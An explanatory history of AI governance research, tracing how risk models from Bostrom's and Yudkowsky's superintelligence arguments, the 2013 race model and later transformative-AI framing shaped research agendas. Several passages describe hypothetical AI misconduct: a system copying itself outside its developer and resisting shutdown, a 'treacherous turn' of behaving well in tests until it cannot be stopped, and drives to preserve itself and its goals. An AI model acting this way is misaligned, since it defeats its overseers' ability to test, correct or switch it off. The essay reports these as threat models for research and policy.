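# How the motivation for AI governance work changed as ideas of AI risk diversified

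## What a model of AI risk is and how it directs governance research

AI governance means the norms, institutions, laws and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. It includes statutes, but also a company's rule about who may use its newest model and a custom among researchers of withholding certain results. *AI Governance*, Dafoe's overview chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, also gives the term a normative sense, the aspiration that these norms and institutions promote good decisions.

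Most scholars of AI law, ethics and policy started from problems such as discrimination, privacy, liability and the power of technology companies. A smaller community started from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all important cognitive tasks. The history that follows is mainly about that community. Even Dafoe, who comes from it, writes that only part of the field explicitly puts extreme risks first.

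### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes outcomes that people survive, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many people who worry about existential risk are longtermists, since extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. But even someone who gives no weight to future people has reason to prevent an event that would kill everyone now alive.

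A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system can therefore be fully aligned with its user and still be dangerous to everyone else.

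Two further terms describe how harm comes about. Misuse risk is harm from a person using AI for bad ends. Accident risk is unintended harm from an AI system that its developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented, and researchers usually include misalignment in this category. Later writers added structural risk, which is harm that grows out of incentives and competition among many actors, with no single person at fault. None of these terms indicates how severe the harm is, so an accident could be anything from a warehouse robot dropping a crate to human extinction.

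Four organisations recur in the history, and two of them no longer exist under the names that older sources use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about civilisation's prospects. It closed on 16 April 2024. According to FHI, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts.

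The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013 (Burden gives 2012).

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, developed within FHI under Allan Dafoe. It became an independent nonprofit in 2021 and is now led by Ben Garfinkel. The centre took its name in 2018 but had forerunners at Yale in 2016 and at Oxford in 2017, so its founding date depends on which of these one counts.

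Open Philanthropy, which has funded much of this work, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has funded AI safety work since 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Four questions behind a research agenda

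A risk model is an account of how AI leads to serious harm. Anyone who builds one for governance has to settle what causes the harm, who could prevent it, when they must act, and how.

Safety engineers use the term more strictly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as laying out the causal steps that lead from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm, then estimating how likely that scenario is and how severe its outcome would be. Decision-makers need the estimates to weigh one danger against another, and the scenarios keep the estimates from omitting whole pathways to harm. Touzet and colleagues complain that public attempts at estimation mostly stop at measuring what AI models can do. An AI model's score on a test of biological knowledge, for example, is an input to a risk model, whose output should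 be expressed as likelihood and amount of harm.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a full calculation of this kind by the researcher Luca Righetti. He supposed that AI raised the proportion of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and reached similar median estimates, though with wide uncertainty. The figures are rough, but the calculation lets critics dispute each step separately.

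A governance researcher instead reads such a chain to find a link that somebody could break. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts the relevant facts into three kinds of "strategic parameters". Technical parameters concern what systems will exist, how soon, and why they might be dangerous. Deployment parameters concern who will build them and how they are likely to behave. Governance parameters concern when and why an intervention could work. Together they cover the four questions above, and the review treats different views about them as the cruxes underlying different approaches to policy. A researcher who expects three or four companies to build every system that matters will want to know how those companies make decisions, while one who expects thousands of builders will instead ask about chips, supply chains and policing.

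A research agenda, a stated list of questions with reasons for their priority, follows in this way from a risk model, but it also depends on where more work would help most. People who agree entirely about the danger can therefore still work on different questions. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, by how little money others already give to them, and by how much additional money would help. Of these, only importance depends on how the harm happens. Similarly, Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his insider history of FHI, that its members left many worthy topics to others and looked for the place where their own extra effort would count most.

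### One system, two catastrophes

Suppose a company has trained a single system that writes software, plans over weeks and finds weaknesses in computer networks better than any human team.

In one version of the story, the company loses control of the system. During training, the system acquires a goal that nobody intended. While engineers are using it on internal projects, it copies itself to machines outside the company and works to prevent anyone from switching it off. The people who decided how to train the system and how much freedom to give it could have prevented this, as could anyone able to constrain them, such as a regulator. They could have tested for unintended goals, limited what the system could reach, or decided to wait. But they had to act before the system had the freedom to do damage, perhaps well before any customer saw it, because they might not get a second chance to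 correct a system capable of resisting correction. The technical research question is how a developer could know that a system's goals are the intended ones before relying on it, and the governance question is what would induce a company to wait when its competitor might not.

Now suppose that training went well and the system does exactly what its user asks, but the user belongs to a criminal group and wants help breaking into hospital networks. Research that made the system more faithful to its user's intentions would not help and might make things worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides such scenarios into an actor, a target and a vector, which is the route of the attack. Each of the three involves people who were absent from the loss-of-control scenario. Police can pursue the criminals, hospitals can repair their software, and the developer can decide who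 gets access and which requests the system should refuse.

The timing of intervention is also less strict. Release is still important, but a developer that runs the system on its own computers can cut off an abusive user after the first attack. A developer that has published the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot take them back. The research question becomes how much the system adds to what the attacker could already do. It may let an unskilled person do what only an expert could do before, or let an expert attack a hundred hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one. These two cases call for different defences.

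The kind of evidence changes as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* measures harm from cyberattacks in US dollars and, where records exist, selects scenarios that have been common in the past. Selecting scenarios this way is sensible for crime, but it would exclude the loss of control over a superintelligence, which has never happened. Compared with people who study misuse, those who care most about unprecedented events have therefore had to rely far more on argument and analogy, which has made their claims easier to criticize.

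Writers don't even agree on what "threat modelling" means. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term for cases with an adversary who means harm, so it fits the hospital attack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also avoids it as a general label, because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. But many writers use it for every kind of AI risk, and *Advanced AI Governance* lists takeover by a misaligned system among its "threat models".

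The same policy can look different depending on which risk someone has in mind. In Sandberg's account of the dispute over openness in AI development, some people think that sharing research lowers risk by narrowing disparities and letting more people contribute, while others think it spreads dangerous capabilities. Someone thinking about the hospital attack will give great weight to that spread, but someone thinking about lost control may care more about whether outsiders can inspect the system, or whether publication helps rivals catch up and so shortens the time for caution. FHI's own work on AI governance leaned towards lost control. Sandberg writes that its main focus was risk from AI systems "with no human maliciousness", although it also took up malicious use.

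### Private, published and persuasive reasons

Sources on this history often infer a group's risk model directly from its publications. This confuses a person's reason for entering the field with the reason an organisation gives for what it publishes and the reason that persuades an official to act.

FHI's early years show how much the first two can differ. The institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the staff felt strongly constrained to write papers that were "academically legible" and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but he allows that a fair amount of that research may have been done more for the grants than for the mission. Enhancement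 interested the staff too, and Sandberg, an insider writing after the event, warns that his account is not unbiased. Still, a reader who inferred the staff's motives from those papers would misjudge how much each topic mattered to them.

People with very different private reasons for supporting AI governance work may be able to accept the same published reasons. Coefficient Giving justifies its spending on AI safety as a response to market failure, arguing that a company collects the rewards of a more capable system at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others. An economist who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could accept this argument. GovAI's research centres on threats to security from general-purpose AI, but it also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

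The choice of reasons narrows again when the audience is officials, who have mandates and limited time. In his letter introducing the latest annual report, Garfinkel asks how decision-makers can get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely while protecting the public from harms "ranging from economic dislocation to threats to national security". He does not mention extinction. The economic concerns are real ones for GovAI, whose researchers spent part of 2025 measuring how much of American firms' work language models could affect and comparing the cost of data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The letter is good evidence of what GovAI thinks will interest a government, but not of what most worries its staff. Dafoe is more open about adjusting his reasons to his audience. He grants that out-of-control AI "can seem implausible to some" and suggests that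 those people begin instead with the old political problem of controlling armies, corporations and parties, which societies have only partly solved.

For this reason, a change in what an organisation writes is ambiguous. A research group that begins to publish on national security may have changed its mind about the danger, hired different people or found a new audience. Memoirs and arguments among colleagues are better evidence of private motives, while testimony and briefings are better evidence of the reasons people give to persuade others, though people in both kinds of source are partly trying to make an impression.

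At MIRI, the three reasons are now nearly the same. Yudkowsky and his co-founders started the institute to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years he had concluded that aligning it with human values would be a separate problem. MIRI now tells the public and policymakers that the default outcome is human extinction, so it asks them to stop all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

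## The first agenda: one superintelligence and the race to build it, to 2015

MIRI's founders set out to build a smarter-than-human machine. Yudkowsky came to worry about the goals such a machine would have, and his reasons became the starting point for long-term work on AI policy. He presented these reasons in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), published in a volume on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed them most fully. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

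### The argument step by step

The mathematician I. J. Good observed in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing such machines. It could build a more capable successor, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor, where little seems to happen until each fission causes, on average, slightly more than one further fission, after which the reaction grows by itself. If AI works like this, decades of slow progress are no evidence that progress will stay slow.

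Such speed could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a lead of a few months might be enough. A country one generation ahead in weapons probably cannot safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, but a country that fits many generations of research into those months might. Leads of that length are common in the history of weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed extensive espionage to keep its delay to four years.

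People disputed this step from the start. Hanson, an economist, debated it online with Yudkowsky in late 2008 and expected progress to spread across many firms. The computer scientist Ernest Davis later objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power (quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*).

The system's goals matter so much because nobody could overrule it. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, is compatible with any goal. A system would therefore not become benevolent just by becoming more capable. His "instrumental convergence" thesis, which developed an idea of Stephen Omohundro's, is that many different goals give a system the same reasons to stay in operation, protect its goal from change and acquire resources.

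Bostrom's best-known illustration uses a deliberately absurd case to show that a harmless-looking instruction can leave out almost everything people care about. A system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Limiting the order to one million paperclips doesn't obviously help, because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

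Testing might not reveal such a goal, because a system with a goal its developers would forbid has a reason to behave well while they can still switch it off. A good test record therefore would not distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one that was behaving well to avoid being switched off. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the change in behaviour once developers can no longer stop the system. Shulman and Armstrong had already warned that many systems could appear benevolent in safety tests, while they were weak, and cause great harm once they were powerful.

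This leaves developers with one chance. Engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures, but here the first serious failure might leave them unable to fix anything. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* described a proposed remedy, which was to give the system human goals before it improved itself beyond human control. The paper also argued that people find it very hard to specify what they want.

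Making an off switch work proved harder than it sounds. Burden summarises work by Nate Soares and colleagues on a system that assigns some value to being shut down. The system resists shutdown if that value is too low and provokes its overseers into pressing the button if it is too high. A system that is exactly indifferent has an incentive to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever they go badly.

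Most of this reasoning concerns an idealised agent that always acts to maximise some quantity. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way, so human-level intelligence does not require it. Nobody in 2008 or 2014 had a system to test the argument on, and critics later questioned nearly every premise. The premise about decisive advantage mattered most for governance. Without such an advantage, a misaligned system could still do harm, but no single project's conduct would settle the outcome for everyone.

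### From the argument to questions about governance

If one project may settle the outcome, it matters a great deal who runs it. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would let whoever chose its goal decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the system would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and would act only where those wishes agree. Part of the proposal's purpose was political. Bostrom explains in his book that it would keep a few programmers from imposing their own values and give everyone else less reason to fight over who built the system first. A member of the Taliban and a secular humanist could both accept it, since each expects that better-informed people would come to share his view.

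How careful a project is matters as much as who runs it. Checking a system takes time, so a developer who stops to check may lose to one who does not. Competition also makes it hard to decide how open to be, because secrecy holds rivals back but makes it harder for them to trust one another. Merging rival projects would remove the competition between them, but it would concentrate power in whoever controlled the joint project.

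People might also be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up ones that protect against them. The principle is difficult to apply. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, sets out proposals to slow both machine superintelligence and the enhancement of human intelligence. Cleverer researchers might be more likely to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but they might also build one sooner.

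Yudkowsky had limited hopes for policy. He sorted strategies by whether they needed the cooperation of everyone, a majority or one concentrated group, and thought plans that needed everyone were unworkable. A small team that solved the technical problem and finished first would need almost nobody's permission. On that view, governance was mostly a way to give such a team more time.

### Arms control for an intelligence explosion

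Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI development. Others had replied that competition between countries would defeat it, as it had defeated attempts to stop nuclear proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, examined how the two cases differed. He and Armstrong later compared them in more detail and found reasons both for and against expecting regulation of AI to work.

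States had stronger reasons to agree about AI than about nuclear weapons. A country whose rival acquires nuclear weapons can still rely on deterrence or an ally's protection. Neither would defend it against a rival's intelligence explosion, and an accident in any laboratory might kill its citizens too. Shulman and Armstrong regarded drones and other automated weapons as a side issue, because a military that lags slightly in those can still use its older weapons.

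Keeping an agreement would be harder, however. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout a country. Ordinary AI research also brings economic and medical benefits, so governments would have to give up something valuable to avoid a distant and unfamiliar danger. And punishment might come too late, since a state that cheated in secret could become strong enough to ignore sanctions.

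Shulman and Armstrong noticed a further problem that does not depend on bad intentions. The states with the most optimistic estimates of the risk would be the most willing to proceed, so the least worried would tend to lead the race. Shulman and Armstrong's one hopeful suggestion was that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive lead without causing a catastrophe, and that those powers could then enforce safety rules and "go slow". This would reduce the danger of an accident by accepting the danger of domination. They did not treat domination as a minor danger, and named permanent totalitarianism as a possible result.

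Other proposals from the period varied widely, despite the shared fear behind them. According to the survey in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), Bill Joy wants a complete moratorium on research into human-level AI, while John McGinnis wants the United States to sharply accelerate the development of "friendly" AI. Grant Wilson proposes a treaty, and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox propose review boards at universities. The survey describes Shulman as advocating global surveillance to detect rogue projects, and Ben Goertzel as suggesting that a limited AI could do the surveillance.

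Dewey (2014), in slides from Oxford, gave a reason why a careful first project might not be enough. He described someone accidentally misusing a very powerful planning system, which then acquires resources and neutralises threats as a side effect of its task. Even if each use carries a small risk, catastrophe becomes likely over many uses. His options therefore included regulating or centralising some kinds of AI, as well as better safety engineering.

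### A model of the race

All these proposals assumed that competition makes developers less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model to work out when this happens and how large the effect is.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its project has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by reducing its safety.

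A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, while at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams each know both capabilities. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival must reduce its own safety to just below s − D. That safety level is also the rival's chance of success, and so its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is its enmity. The rival has no reason to overtake as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses safety of D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1, which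 is the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. If the leader then chose a safety of 0.8, the rival could win with a safety of almost 0.5, which is worth more to the rival than the 0.4 it expects if the leader wins. So the leader takes a risk that it would avoid if it could trust the rival to hold back.

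When no team knows any capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces safety by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is δse/μ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is δ/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), again with a ceiling of 1. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and less capable teams take greater risks.

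The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. Armstrong and colleagues found that this always happens when teams know either no team's capability or every team's, unless the risk is already zero. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team taking desperate risks is less likely to win. For example, at enmity 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

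Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know whether the race is close cannot respond to a rival just behind it. According to the abstract, danger increases in general the more teams know, but the body of the paper shows that full information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, enmity of 0.2 and μ of 0.5, the risk is about 35% when everyone knows everything and 72% when each team knows only about itself.

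The practical advice was mostly to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging projects. Coherent extrapolated volition could also reduce it. If every team intended to install this same goal on behalf of all humanity, a rival's success would be nearly as good as one's own, and enmity would be close to zero. Secrecy was harder to deal with, because the authors recognised that hiding capabilities could interfere with the trust an agreement depends on.

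Nobody knows how to measure enmity or μ for a real laboratory, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful because it shows that a race can be very dangerous even when everyone in it would prefer a safe AI to a disaster.

### Bostrom's strategic picture and the first lists of questions

Bostrom used the same reasoning to argue for collaboration in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, "The strategic picture". *Superintelligence 28*, another guide from the reading group, summarises his argument that collaboration should increase safety, slow progress down, reduce the damage from conflict and spread ideas about safety. It should also produce fairer outcomes, which may be easier to negotiate than they sound. People gain less from each additional unit of wealth, so a share of an enormous gain could satisfy almost everyone.

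The best time to agree would be early, while nobody knows who stands to benefit most, but few people take the subject seriously enough to negotiate at that stage. Bostrom therefore proposed a modest step for the present, a "common good principle" under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Endorsing a principle that early requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would do once they were ahead in the race.

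Researchers also began to propose specific research projects. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published a list of research questions on "superintelligence strategy" in 2014. *Superintelligence 28* drew on it to suggest further questions, including which technology projects governments monitor, shut down or nationalise, what happens when one country bans a technology that others pursue, and how much warning policymakers would have before human-level AI arrived. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser proposed compiling the concrete ways in which an AI better than humans at any cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs. This would have tested the inference from superior intelligence to power, which Davis disputed. Grace and Muehlhauser expected only a narrow range of venues to publish the result.

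These questions were more empirical than the argument behind them, and a historian or political scientist could work on many of them without believing in an intelligence explosion. But they were still chosen on the basis of the risk model. Governments appear in them mainly as possible owners of the decisive project, or as officials it might surprise.

### The people outside the race

In the race model, only the competing teams make decisions. Customers cannot refuse an unsafe product, voters cannot object, and no court or regulator can impose a penalty. The race has only one round, so nobody learns from a small accident.

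Suppose the model also had a regulator who barred every team from going below a safety level of 0.5. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader could then choose 0.8, because the rival would have to go below 0.5 to overtake it. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 20%. This assumes the regulator can measure precautions and bind every competitor, which Shulman and Armstrong doubted anyone could do across borders.

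Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, pointed out several of these omissions in comments that *Superintelligence 28* reproduces. He noted that firms already race one another in ordinary markets, and that consumers may reward the careful ones. Safety might even improve performance, particularly in systems that work closely with people for long periods. He also thought "AI" was too coarse a category, since researchers can build many kinds of system with different risks, and that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if progress is "a long and incremental slog". Brundage still considered the race model worthwhile, chiefly for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

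One participant in the reading group replied that such help from markets was irrelevant, because effort does the most good where incentives push the wrong way. This is a fair reason to study the worst case but a weaker reason to neglect ordinary institutions, since researchers need to know what those institutions can do before they can tell where incentives fail.

Perry and Uuk complain that the literature on AI risk had discussed many policies but rarely how governments make them. Early writers asked what a state should do about superintelligence, and mostly treated the state as a single actor that could carry out their proposals. But a surveillance programme may become weaker as it passes through a legislature and an agency, or expand to serve other purposes.

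Some of the same people were also beginning to consider a world without one winner. Muehlhauser's co-author Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, a research project that held a workshop on 26 January 2015 about "multipolar" scenarios, in which there are many powerful actors. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* records the questions participants suggested about how such a world might arise, what would happen in it and how to keep it safe.

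## A research field with a wider list of dangers, 2015–2018

People who feared superintelligence met leading AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, three weeks before AI Impacts held its workshop on worlds with many powerful actors. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit concerned with existential risk, organised the conference and then issued an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, names some of the first signatories. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed, along with all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and Tom Dietterich, president of a large association of AI researchers.

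The letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, in fields ranging from economics and law to computer security. It mentions "potential pitfalls", which could mean almost any danger, so signatories didn't have to agree about much. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 11,251 signatures. On 15 January, within days of the letter's release, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants to carry out its programme, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

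Two years later, the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles. The last is close to the common good principle that Bostrom had proposed in *Superintelligence*, and another is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Both come from the older worry about a race to superintelligence, but the list also includes principles on personal privacy and on an arms race in autonomous weapons. People with different fears could endorse the list together, though it included no guidance on what to do when two principles conflicted.

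### Defining AI by its effects

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the institute's grants, decided to spend more senior staff time on AI risk that year than on any other cause. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, explained the decision in two essays. One of them, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes a few small organisations working on these risks. Most were connected to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money and time will do the most good. Few people at these organisations had substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

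The other essay supplied the new field with its central term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that a technology could meet in any of three ways:

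- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

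Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with human minds across nearly every domain. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI depends only on a system's effect on the world, so a system that designs experiments brilliantly but can do little else might qualify. His definition does not require an intelligence explosion, a decisive strategic advantage or a machine with the wrong goals. An economist who expected automation to remove most wages, or a political scientist worried that cheap surveillance would help dictators, could therefore join the field without accepting any of those ideas. They still had to accept that AI might change the world as much as Karnofsky's definition requires, which many people working on discrimination or privacy saw no need to assume.

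The wider term also made it easier to argue that the subject was urgent, because a broad category is at least as likely as any narrower one inside it. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, partly because, he said, there were many possible routes to it, some of which would not require replicating most functions of the human brain. But his estimate was for the arrival of the technology, which he expected to be good on balance, and a reader could easily mistake it for the chance of a specific catastrophe that he thought much less likely.

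The funding priorities were narrower than the definition. Karnofsky divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and "other risks", by which he mainly meant the effects of automation on jobs and inequality. He was less inclined to work on these other risks because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract attention from other people anyway. Accidents included the familiar case of a capable system pursuing a badly specified goal. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, given the precautions he expected people to take, but that the stakes might still make the risk very important. He also wanted people with policy expertise to study misuse, perhaps beginning with existing problems such as drones and surveillance. He thought attention could usefully shift towards misuse if technical researchers found promising ways to prevent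 accidents.

He did not want governments to regulate AI yet, because regulation might slow down useful, low-risk systems or push research underground or abroad. He was even willing to fund institutions that would simply argue against regulation for the foreseeable future, provided their analysis was careful. To test his views, he and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but some of the prominent researchers they thought most likely to be sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations are weak evidence of opinion in the profession.

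Daniel Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute, described a further set of problems to an audience of effective altruists in *Potential risks from advanced AI*. He used "strategic risks" to mean harm caused by how powerful actors respond to advanced AI and choose to use it. He thought the community had historically given these risks less emphasis.

### Recruits with little to do

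The field soon attracted more people than it could use. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a guide to working in AI policy and strategy and tried out a specialist career coach. Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, recommended the guide but warned that most people, including extremely talented ones, would struggle to contribute directly in the near term.

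Flynn (2017) argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the field was held back because its basic questions were still tangled together. He called the work of separating them "disentanglement research" and named Bostrom as a master of it. Ben Garfinkel contributed the example that nobody had a good list of the ways AI might develop, from steady improvement like that of industrial machinery to a sudden jump. Without one, nobody could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but do harm in C. Flynn thought much concrete policy work had to wait until researchers could make statements like that.

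He had two main reasons for caution. First, he thought early choices were hard to undo, since a legislature rarely passes the opposite of a law it has just adopted, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Second, he distrusted ordinary rules of thumb. He had heard thoughtful people make tentative but plausible arguments that openness, competition law and public attention to AI risk might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be beneficial. He found these ideas very counterintuitive.

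Given this uncertainty, Flynn thought governments could safely follow only three recommendations: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments in neutral countries. Miles Brundage replied in the same post that such projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who allowed inspections.

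One commenter objected that waiting also had risks, because other people, less concerned with rigour or welfare, would make recommendations in the meantime and gain influence by acting early. China had already published a national AI strategy. The commenter also doubted that more research would ever bring much certainty about such problems.

This disagreement depends partly on the risk model. If the decisive period is some way off and a mistake now could make it permanently worse, a few years of study seem worth the wait. But if the main concern is surveillance that governments are already installing, every year of delay does harm. Flynn's advice was for people concerned about the later, decisive period. He told them to spend the wait acquiring skills and influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act together at short notice when the strategy became clear.

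The field was now defined more broadly, but its recruits still learned the older argument. Flynn suggested a few short introductions for newcomers and added that, once they were interested, "the best resource remains *Superintelligence*". He later marked the post "No longer endorsed". The label includes no reason, so we cannot tell from it whether he changed his mind about the delay, the book or the job market.

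### Dafoe's agenda and its four catastrophes

In August 2018, FHI published the broad research agenda that Flynn had promised in the post. Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* divides the field into three clusters, which he explains by comparing it to building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and what it would take to make them safe, like studying the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers the competing interests of companies, governments, publics and researchers, like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. "AI ideal governance" covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which Dafoe compares to the master plan. An earlier draft, which Flynn quoted, had a fourth cluster for crafting policies. The published version omits it, which fits the view that policy should wait, although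 Dafoe doesn't give that as the reason.

The first of the agenda's four sources of catastrophe is robust totalitarianism. Rulers have historically needed soldiers and officers willing to repress the population. Autonomous weapons could remove that check, and lie detection and constant surveillance would help a government find its opponents before they organised.

Second, AI could lead to war between great powers, including nuclear war. A country that expects a rival's AI to give it an overwhelming advantage may be tempted to attack first. Automated systems might also escalate a crisis faster than people could manage it, even if nobody wanted to fight.

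The third source, described in *Superintelligence*, is a broadly superhuman system whose values do not fully match human ones. Dafoe cites the 2013 race model to argue that competition makes such a system more likely.

Finally, people who escape all three dangers might still lose what they value through competition, even if no one acts maliciously and nothing malfunctions. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between pursuing what it cares about and doing whatever brings more wealth and power, and those who choose wealth and power gain an advantage over the others. Dafoe calls this "value erosion" and credits Dewey with stating it clearly.

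Only the catastrophe described in *Superintelligence* requires a misaligned system. Dafoe notes that political dynamics could cause disaster before AI reaches human level. He also distinguishes accidents involving a particular system from "AI systemic risks", which emerge as many actors compete and cooperate. He made this idea central to an essay in 2020.

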